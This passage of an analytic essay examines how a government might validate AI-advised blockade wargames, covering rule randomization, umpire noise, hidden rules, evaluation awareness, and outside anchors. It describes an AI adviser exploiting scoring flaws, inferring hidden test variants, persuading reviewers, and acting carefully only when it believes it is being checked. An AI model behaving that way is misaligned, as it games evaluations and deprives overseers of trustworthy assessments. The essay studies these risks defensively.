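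Reality must also lie within the randomized range, and for wargames this is the harder condition. If none of the nine games resembles the war, the third step of the proof does not apply to it. Designers could widen the range to make a match more likely, but that weakens the guarantee. For an infinite family of simulators, Chen and colleagues divide the main part of their limit by the chance of drawing one close to reality, so a 1 per cent chance makes that part a hundred times larger. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, narrow the range by fitting it to recorded data from the real system, but their proofs still assume that the family of simulators includes that system.

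Engineers have met the same limit in practice. He and Xu describe a project in which randomizing the physics wasn't enough to make a four-legged robot walk outside the simulator. The engineers first had to improve their model of its motors, and then randomized what they were still unsure of. According to the survey, the hardest simulator errors are structural, meaning the equations are wrong and not just the numbers in them. In one experiment with cloth, a robot trained in randomized simulations succeeded about 90 per cent of the time at the easiest real task but only about 40 per cent at diagonal folding. Wider randomization helped less with cloth than changing what the robot carried over from the simulator.

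Wrong percentages in a loss table are a parameter error, like a wrong friction setting. Giving players no way to cut the undersea power cable is a structural error, which randomizing the percentages cannot fix.

### Ten rule variants

Suppose the designers write ten variants of the rules for the blockade game. One exploit gains 3 points in three of them and nothing in the rest, and another gains 2 points in all ten. If the adviser knows that the test will use one of the three variants where the first exploit works, it does best with that exploit. If the designers draw the variant at random and keep the result secret, the adviser does better with the second exploit, because the first gains only 0.9 points on average.

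Randomization has reduced the gain from the best available exploit from 3 points to 2. If each exploit also loses a point because it ties up ships, the one that works in three variants no longer yields a net gain. But, as with averaging, the adviser's search now moves towards the flaw that all ten variants share.

The result also depends on how the designers draw the variants. Suppose they score each plan in only one variant, drawn at random for that plan, and 20 of the adviser's plans use the exploit that works in three of the ten variants. The chance that at least one of the 20 gets a favourable draw is 99.9 per cent, and that plan gains 3 points and beats the plans that gain 2. To avoid this, the designers can score every plan in all ten variants or score the leading plans again on a fresh draw.

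An adviser that can react during play may also be able to tell from the first few rulings which variant it is in. It could then use the 3-point exploit in the three variants where that works and the 2-point exploit in the other seven, for an average of 2.3 points. Robots succeed in randomized simulators partly because they learn to recognise their surroundings, and the same ability would help an adviser exploit each variant separately. If the designers instead publish new variants every year, the adviser can search again, as Eurisko did when the organisers changed its tournament's rules.

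Randomization does more when designers apply it to a flaw they know about. The fixed last turn is the clearest example. If they draw the final week from between week 16 and week 24, the adviser can still plan to run out of everything in week 24. If the game instead has a 95 per cent chance of continuing after each week, no week is known to be the last. A plan that empties the stores in week 20 then has a 95 per cent chance, if the game reaches that week, of leaving the island to get through week 21 with nothing.

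Even then the adviser would give too little weight to the distant future, since a week 20 weeks ahead has only a 36 per cent chance of being played. Borrowing an ally's tankers in return for a postwar naval base would also still seem to have no downside.

### Umpires who change their rulings

Human and AI umpires add some randomness whether or not anyone wants it. Epstein measured this randomness in the experiment with scripted players and fixed dice rolls. For each of 378 actions from nine games, a player stated the chance of success and the umpire set the number a twenty-sided die had to reach. The same AI umpires then ruled again.

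Under semi-rigid adjudication, 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes changed. Under free adjudication, 14 to 16 per cent changed. Replacing one AI umpire with another company's raised this by only about three percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

Unpredictable rulings may not make free adjudication harder to exploit, because an adviser that wants a high average score doesn't need to count on any particular ruling. Individual rulings changed, but the average chance of success was similar under every AI umpire, between 67 and 77 per cent, and the rulebook gave 74 per cent. All of them were more generous than the players, who had claimed 59 per cent on average, so if that generosity was a mistake, every umpire made it.

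Making an umpire's rulings less predictable doesn't make them more accurate. Suppose an umpire overrates decoys by ten points on average, and its rulings vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of ten points. Averaging a hundred rulings removes most of the random variation but leaves the ten-point error. An adviser that has seen those rulings can also estimate the umpire's average leniency to within about two points, so randomizing slows the adviser's learning but doesn't prevent it. Randomizing also makes it harder to pick the best plan, because if a hundred equally good plans get one ruling each, the top-scoring plan will gain about 25 points from luck alone.

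Designers might hope that disagreement within a panel would show which rulings to distrust. A similar approach has worked for robots. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) warns that an average over randomized simulators can understate the real danger, and its method penalises actions whose results differ between simulators. Two real robots trained with this method stayed within their safety limits. But the paper notes that disagreement is an especially good guide when the simulators are close to reality.

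In Epstein's panel, disagreement among the umpires barely predicted whether the panel would reverse the rulebook's outcome. The panel reversed it in 9 per cent of the cases where the umpires nearly agreed and in 11 per cent of those where they differed widely, and the correlation between the spread of their estimates and a reversal was 0.02. The umpires could also have said they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 individual rulings.

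However, more consistent rulings can be easier to exploit. In Epstein's rulebook, the number the die has to reach depends on the player's own claim. A player who claims a 60 per cent chance needs a 9 or higher, while one who claims 90 per cent needs only a 3, so exaggerating from 60 to 90 raises the real chance of success by 30 percentage points. Under semi-rigid adjudication, one AI umpire kept the rulebook's number in 93 per cent of its rulings, so an adviser's exaggeration would usually have gone uncorrected. Under free adjudication, the umpires' numbers followed the players' claims much less closely, and the panel's hardly followed them at all. The scripted players never tried to exaggerate, so Epstein didn't observe this weakness, which follows from the rule itself. Loss tables built from outside data, as in the Naval War College's version of rigid adjudication, don't have it.

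### Secrets an adviser can guess

Hiding the rules helps only if the adviser can't work them out. Much of what umpires believe is in print. The American, British and German armed forces publish wargaming handbooks, and their doctrine and the histories that officers study are often public. A language model may have been trained on all of it. It may not be able to work out the exact loss table for a particular game, but it can guess that a former submariner will rate submarines highly and that few umpires will allow an attack on a hospital ship.

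Guesses of this kind are most reliable where the umpires agree, because a belief they all share is the most likely to appear in the books. A single umpire's private quirk is much harder to guess. Like averaging and random draws, secrecy therefore works best against game-specific errors and worst against shared ones.

Scores also reveal the rules over time, and an umpire's explanations reveal them faster. Yet players and reviewers want explanations. Epstein writes that, under the German handbook, umpires should communicate their rulings openly so that players keep their confidence in the game. A government can partly resolve this conflict by recording the reason for every ruling and showing the record to reviewers but not to the adviser. It would still have to keep the record out of the training data for the adviser's next version.

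### Recognizing a test

An adviser may also recognise that it is in a game. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models records of tests and of ordinary use and asked them to tell the two apart. The models ranked a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families compared. A wargame with numbered turns and an invented crisis would probably be easier to spot than many of these tests.

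An AI adviser that never mentions being tested may still distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models, and in all of them a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity.

A model can notice a test without acting on it. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell the difference when asked. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments with mixed results. In some, changing a model's internal sense of being tested altered its behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In others, adding or removing a model's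 written remarks about being tested had little or no effect on its answers.

How much it matters whether the adviser knows it is writing for a game depends on what the government is testing. If the government wants to score a particular plan for supplying the island, that knowledge doesn't affect the score. The danger is that the plan exploits the game's rules, and hiding them reduces that risk to the extent that the adviser can't guess them.

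If the government wants to know whether to trust the adviser in a future crisis, it matters much more whether the adviser recognises that it is in a game. An adviser might empty the stores in a game because it knows that nobody will go hungry, then give prudent advice in a real blockade. Or it might be careful only while it believes that someone is checking. The government can't distinguish these cases by the game score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

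Hidden tests can still be somewhat useful if an adviser recognises only some of them. If it recognises 80 per cent and its misses are independent, the chance that it recognises all of a set of 20 is only about 1 per cent. But the misses may not be independent, since a shared feature such as numbered turns could reveal every test. The designers would do better to hide their games among ordinary planning requests in the same format. This is easier for routine supply problems than for a war that the staff have never had to plan.

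## Whether outside checks can detect an error that every game shares

Since the scores can't reveal an error that all nine games share, a government has to look for it with evidence from outside the games. It also needs that evidence for the limit on average overstatement, which depends on v, the variance of the games' averaged error. But this evidence has errors of its own, which can make the games look less or more accurate than they are.

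### One anchor or two

Let z be the nine games' averaged error on a plan, leaving out any constant offset. An anchor puts the plan's real value at q + η, where η is the anchor's own error. Subtracting the anchor from the score therefore gives z − η instead of z. If the two errors are unrelated, the variance of this gap is

Var(z − η) = Var(z) + Var(η)

The extra term is the anchor noise that passes for shared error. To remove it, Afrin and Shihab multiply the gaps from two anchors:

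(z − η₁)(z − η₂) = z² − zη₁ − zη₂ + η₁η₂

If the anchors' errors are unrelated to the games' errors and to each other, the last three terms average zero, leaving only the variance of z.

For example, suppose the games overrate a plan by five points, and each anchor is equally likely to be ten points too high or ten points too low:

| Error of anchor 1 | Error of anchor 2 | Gap from anchor 1 | Gap from anchor 2 | Product of gaps |
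|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | −5 | −5 | 25 |
| +10 | −10 | −5 | 15 | −75 |
| −10 | +10 | 15 | −5 | −75 |
| −10 | −10 | 15 | 15 | 225 |

If the staff had only the first anchor, they would square its gaps and get an average of 125. The products of the two anchors' gaps average 25, which is correct because z is 5 and its square is 25. Both averages would be the same for a plan that the games underrate by five points. With a hundred plans, a variance of 25 limits the expected overstatement to 15 points, while a variance of 125 would raise the limit to 34.

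Afrin and Shihab checked this in a simulation where the true variance was 0.625. One noisy anchor gave estimates from 0.87 to 1.63, depending on how noisy it was. Two anchors gave an estimate of about 0.62 every time.

An anchor that shares the games' mistakes is more dangerous than a noisy one, because it makes the games look more accurate than they are. If both anchors contain half of the games' error, each gap shrinks by half and the estimated variance falls from 25 to about 6. If just one anchor contains the whole error, the estimate falls to zero.

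Afrin and Shihab therefore favour anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge. Choosing reward models from different families isn't enough, since average regret on open-ended questions was 4.0 under one of the two they compared and 7.3 under the other. For the island, shipping records and a panel of engineers would probably be a better pair than two panels of admirals.

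### Blockades that have already ended

History is the only outside check that covers whole campaigns with real losses, including what happened after week 20. The staff could run a historical plan through the nine games and compare its scores with the actual outcome. If an island held out for 20 weeks and starved in week 21, the comparison would expose the error behind the empty-stores plan.

Historians might find ten blockades similar enough to use, but each would show the outcome of only one plan. For new kinds of problem, there may be no past cases. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of questions about pandemics before 2020.

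The link to the games' errors is also fairly strong, because designers read the same histories. If they adjusted all nine games until each reproduced the siege of Malta in the Second World War, a comparison with Malta would show almost no error, even if the games were wrong elsewhere.

Testing the adviser on past cases raises a further problem, since it probably knows how they ended. Researchers who test AI forecasters on past events call this temporal leakage, and they have tried several remedies:

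- Telling the model to ignore later events. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that this fails, because language models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from before the cut-off. Its own method splits the model's reasoning into single claims, dates each one and makes the model rewrite its answer when a claim relies on later information.
- Estimating how much leakage flatters the score and correcting for it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) does this using the gap between the date each question resolved and the date the model's training data ended. It needs questions on both sides of that date, and few blockades will have ended since an adviser's last training run.
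- Removing names. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) cites work that used anonymized headlines to separate hindsight from other knowledge about companies.
- Training a model only on text from before the events. This removes the hindsight, but the government would then be testing a different adviser.

A blockade is harder to anonymise than a headline. An adviser may recognise Malta from its size, its distance from enemy airfields and the number of ships that reached it. The adviser also needs those facts to write a plan, so hiding them makes the test less like the real task.

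Leakage matters less if the staff only want to check the games, because the historical plan's score doesn't depend on what the adviser knows. But umpires who know how the siege ended may make rulings that match that outcome, and nobody can remove that knowledge.

### Exercises with real equipment

A field exercise can measure how fast a port unloads at night, how much diesel a hospital burns or whether crews can follow a complicated convoy schedule. These measurements don't depend on a loss table or an umpire's opinion. But an exercise can't show whether merchant crews would keep sailing after a third of them had died. It also usually stops on a date the organisers chose, and the officers who play the enemy usually learned the same doctrine as the game designers. On those points it is likely to share the games' errors.

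Exercises are expensive, so the sample is small, and counting each plan separately can make it look larger than it is. In DASH 2, a 2025 US Air Force experiment comparing AI software with human planners, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to Air University. For estimating a shared error, that is closer to 20 cases than to 12,000, because all the solutions to one problem involve the same enemy and map.

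A newer programme includes trials outside the computer. DARPA's *DISCORD* (2026) describes a planned AI system that would use live sensor data and detailed simulation to produce a range of different strategies rather than a single best one. That variety would help with checking, since different plans can reveal more errors than the same number of variations on one plan. Sweetspot's *Disruption through Intelligent Strategies, Counter Options, and Resilient Defenses (DISCORD)* (2026), a summary of the contract notice, says that testing will combine real forces, people in simulators and fully simulated forces, and end with an exercise against unfamiliar enemy tactics. Proposals were due in July 2026 and the programme lasts 24 months, so that exercise is unlikely before late 2028.

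### SCEPTER's fast models and trusted simulators

A more detailed simulation is a cheaper check than an exercise, and DARPA has built a programme around such checks. DARPA's *SCEPTER* describes software that searches for new courses of action in simplified models of a conflict, which can include up to 10,000 simulated actors and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time. The programme then tests a few of the best plans in detailed simulators that the military already trusts, and people review those plans.

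The contractors build their fast models in different ways. Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023) reports that BAE Systems runs existing military simulators and uses the results to build a faster imitation of them, which leaves out details that human experts judge to be minor. Parallax Advanced Research has experts draw flowcharts of possible events, and the software explores the paths through them. A retired Air Force master sergeant drew one with almost a thousand events. Charles River Analytics combines rules of thumb from experts with machine learning.

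A plan's overstatement in such a system has two parts:

fast score − real value = (fast score − trusted score) + (trusted score − real value)

The trusted simulator measures the first part. If a plan works only because the fast model leaves out fuel, its score should fall in the trusted simulator, which includes fuel. But the trusted simulator can't detect its own errors, which make up the second part. BAE's fast model is trained on the trusted simulators' output, so it is likely to inherit their errors, and a plan that exploits an inherited error will score well in both. If the trusted simulators also stop in week 20, the empty-stores plan will pass this check.

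A trusted simulator can supply as many cases as the computing budget allows, but of the outside checks, its errors are probably the most closely linked to the games' errors. The link would be weaker if a separate team built the simulator from different data and ran it well past the games' last turn.

Few results are public, and DARPA does not appear to have published how many plans from the fast models still did well in the trusted simulators. Charles River Analytics reports that in the first phase its software played games lasting more than a day, cut training time by a factor of 1,000 and produced plans that people could understand. Those are mostly achievements in speed and scale. DARPA then gave the company $9.9 million for a second phase. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning to find opportunities and weaknesses* reports a $12 million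 second-phase contract for BAE and calls the programme classified, which may explain why other results are not public.

The most useful figure would be how much more the best plans' scores fell than those of randomly chosen plans. If random plans lost two points on average in the trusted simulator and the best plans lost 20, searching the fast model would have inflated the best plans' scores by about 18 points.

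### Forecasts that resolve within weeks

The staff could also compare the games' predictions with upcoming events. All nine games imply estimates of how many tonnes a port can unload in a storm, how quickly insurers withdraw cover after an attack and how long a tanker takes to turn round. Some of these events happen in peacetime and others in other countries' wars.

This anchor can supply far more cases than history can. Paleka and colleagues used news articles to generate 2,621 questions that all resolved within about seven weeks in 2024. Its errors should also be largely independent of the games, because a port's unloading rate doesn't depend on what a wargame designer believed about it. If all nine games let the port unload 12,000 tonnes a day in a storm and the real port unloads only 5,000, the staff have found a shared error and can correct it.

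However, such forecasts cover the steps in a plan and not its final value. An adviser could predict the island's stocks correctly every week and still recommend emptying them by week 20. A forecast of what would happen if the government adopted the plan can be checked only if the government adopts it.

### Reviewers and a persuasive adviser

Expert reviewers can consider the whole plan, including what happens after the game's last turn. Wargamers who think games can only inform a decision would probably rely on this check most. A panel might review dozens of plans in a week, but its members often have the same training as the games' designers.

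The Air Force has used a standard of this kind for AI-generated plans. After DASH 2, Breaking Defense reported that some of the machine's plans wouldn't have worked and that a general expected people to keep checking them for the foreseeable future. Nellis Air Force Base reported that in DASH 3, in September 2025, the best system's plans were 97 per cent viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent for human planners. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training doesn't usually cover such a complex scenario, which may have put the human planners at a disadvantage. The percentages also count workable plans, which aren't necessarily good ways to win.

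The two-anchor method needs the anchors' errors to be unrelated to the games' errors. One objection is that an adviser selected or trained to persuade the reviewers will favour plans that both the reviewers and the games overrate, which would violate this requirement. A review panel that was a good anchor for the staff's own plans could therefore be a bad one for the adviser's.

The staff can make it harder for the adviser to persuade reviewers. A staff officer could rewrite each plan in a standard form, without the adviser's arguments or the game scores. The staff could also mix in plans with planted flaws and count how many of those flaws the reviewers catch, though this tests only for flaws the staff already know about.

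Defenders of outside checks can reply that even an imperfect check narrows the range of possible errors. Without one, a plan that scores 90 in the games could be worth anything from 0 to 100. Suppose reviewers who are never more than 25 points off value it at 40. Its real value is then between 15 and 65, so the game score is at least 25 points too high. If shipping records also show that the plan can't be worth more than 30, the score is 60 to 75 points too high.

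A persuaded panel might value the same plan at 90, which would put its real value between 65 and 100. That range would contradict the shipping records, which the adviser's arguments can't change. The staff would know something was wrong, though they would still have to find out whether the error was in the panel's value or in the records. Persuasion does the most harm when the reviewers are the only outside check.

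The reply therefore works if the staff know how far off each anchor can be. A 25-point margin for the reviewers is a claim about how large their errors can be, and the staff would need cases with known answers to support it.

### Tests that need no right answer

Some checks work even when nobody knows what a plan is worth. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, take them from stated-preference economics, which studies the value of things that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. Economists ask people whether they would accept a given tax in return for an improvement. They have no market price to compare with the answers, so they test whether the answers change as they should when the tax or the improvement changes. For example, fewer people should accept a higher tax, and a larger improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it contains.

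Alexander and Kling gave six language models a published survey about water quality and asked them to advise a household how to vote. They treat a failure as more serious in an adviser than in an ordinary respondent. A respondent may be confused about their own preferences, but an adviser that recommends being willing to pay less for strictly more has made a mistake.

The models' test results differed widely. For a household earning $75,000 a year, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote in all 600 of its first-round answers, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. At that tax, Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended yes, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8 per cent of the time. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued an improvement to a whole region less than the same improvement to only a local area within it.

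The same idea gives two tests for the blockade plan. In both, the staff tell the adviser that the government wants to keep the island supplied until a relief fleet arrives.

- **An irrelevant change:** The relief fleet is due in week 40. The staff move the end of scoring from week 20 to week 28 and change nothing else. The rations and convoy dates should stay the same, because the islanders need just as much food whenever the scoring stops. If the stores now run out in week 28 instead of week 20, the adviser is planning for the score.
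- **A relevant change:** Scoring ends in week 20. The staff move the arrival of the relief fleet from week 22 to week 40. Now the plan should change, with smaller rations or earlier convoys. If the stores run out in week 20 both times, the adviser is ignoring how long the island has to hold out.

Using both tests matters because an adviser may have learned from earlier games that play ends in week 20. It might then ignore the new scoring date and pass the first test, but it would fail the second. The staff should also run each version many times because a model's answers vary. With ten answers per question, Alexander and Kling had a standard error of about 15 percentage points when the votes were evenly split.

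The staff can also apply the second test to the games. All nine games score the empty-stores plan at 90 whether relief is due in week 22 or week 40, although the plan must be worse if the island has to survive another 18 weeks. So in every game, at least one of the two scores is wrong. The staff can detect this shared error without knowing the plan's real value. This doesn't contradict Afrin and Shihab's proof, which allows extra assumptions about how real values behave. The assumption here is that empty stores do more harm in a longer blockade.

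Someone still has to think of the fact to change, so nobody will test a belief that everyone shares, such as the one about hospital ships.

Passing the tests shows only that advice is coherent. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every test of this kind that Alexander and Kling could score, yet they valued the improvements at about four and six times what people did. The human answers may be wrong too, and the tests can't show which answers are right. Alexander and Kling add that a model may pass by following a simple rule of thumb, or because its training data included what economists expect.

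Training an adviser to pass the tests could also make them useless. Paleka and colleagues checked whether AI forecasters' probabilities were consistent, for example whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to one. Some checks had a correlation of more than 0.9 with accuracy. But when they adjusted a forecaster's answers to satisfy particular checks, it improved on those checks without becoming more accurate or doing better on the others. The staff should therefore keep some of their tests away from the adviser and its developers.

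### What ten cases can establish

One historical case can show that a shared error exists, but estimating how large such errors usually are takes many more cases. Suppose historians find ten usable blockades and, unrealistically, know the exact value of the plan followed in each. Suppose also that the games' averaged error has a standard deviation of 6.1 points across them, which is what nine games would have if each were typically off by ten points and ρ were 0.3.

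If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from 4.2 to 11.2 points. With a hundred candidate plans, the limit on expected overstatement could be anywhere from 13 to 34 points. The correlation between any two games would be even less certain, since a measured value of 0.3 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.41 to 0.78. Even if the games had rated all ten plans highly and all ten had succeeded, up to 26 per cent of such plans might fail.

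Imperfect anchors make this worse. Suppose the staff use two independent anchors, each typically off by ten points. The true variance of the games' averaged error is about 38. An estimate of it from ten cases has a standard error of about 45, so the estimate could easily be negative. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the true variance would take about 230 cases.

These figures all rely on bell-curve errors. Afrin and Shihab also offer a guarantee that needs only fixed limits on the scores and anchors, along with two anchors whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the games' errors. It compares two plans for the same problem, so that constant offsets cancel, and repeats this for m separate problems. On a scale from 0 to 1, it adds a safety margin to the estimated variance of

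4√(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

where δ is the accepted chance that the true variance is higher still. With δ at 2.5 per cent and ten pairs of plans, the margin is 1.72. The variance can't exceed 1 on this scale, so the guarantee says nothing.

Afrin and Shihab tried it with 80 pairs of answers to their school mathematics problems. The estimated variance was typically about 0.017, but the margin was 0.61, and the guarantee gave no useful limit for any of the 855 combinations of panel, scoring method and search size. They calculate that a margin as small as the estimate would require about 100,000 pairs. Ten past blockades wouldn't supply even ten pairs, because each shows the outcome of only one plan.
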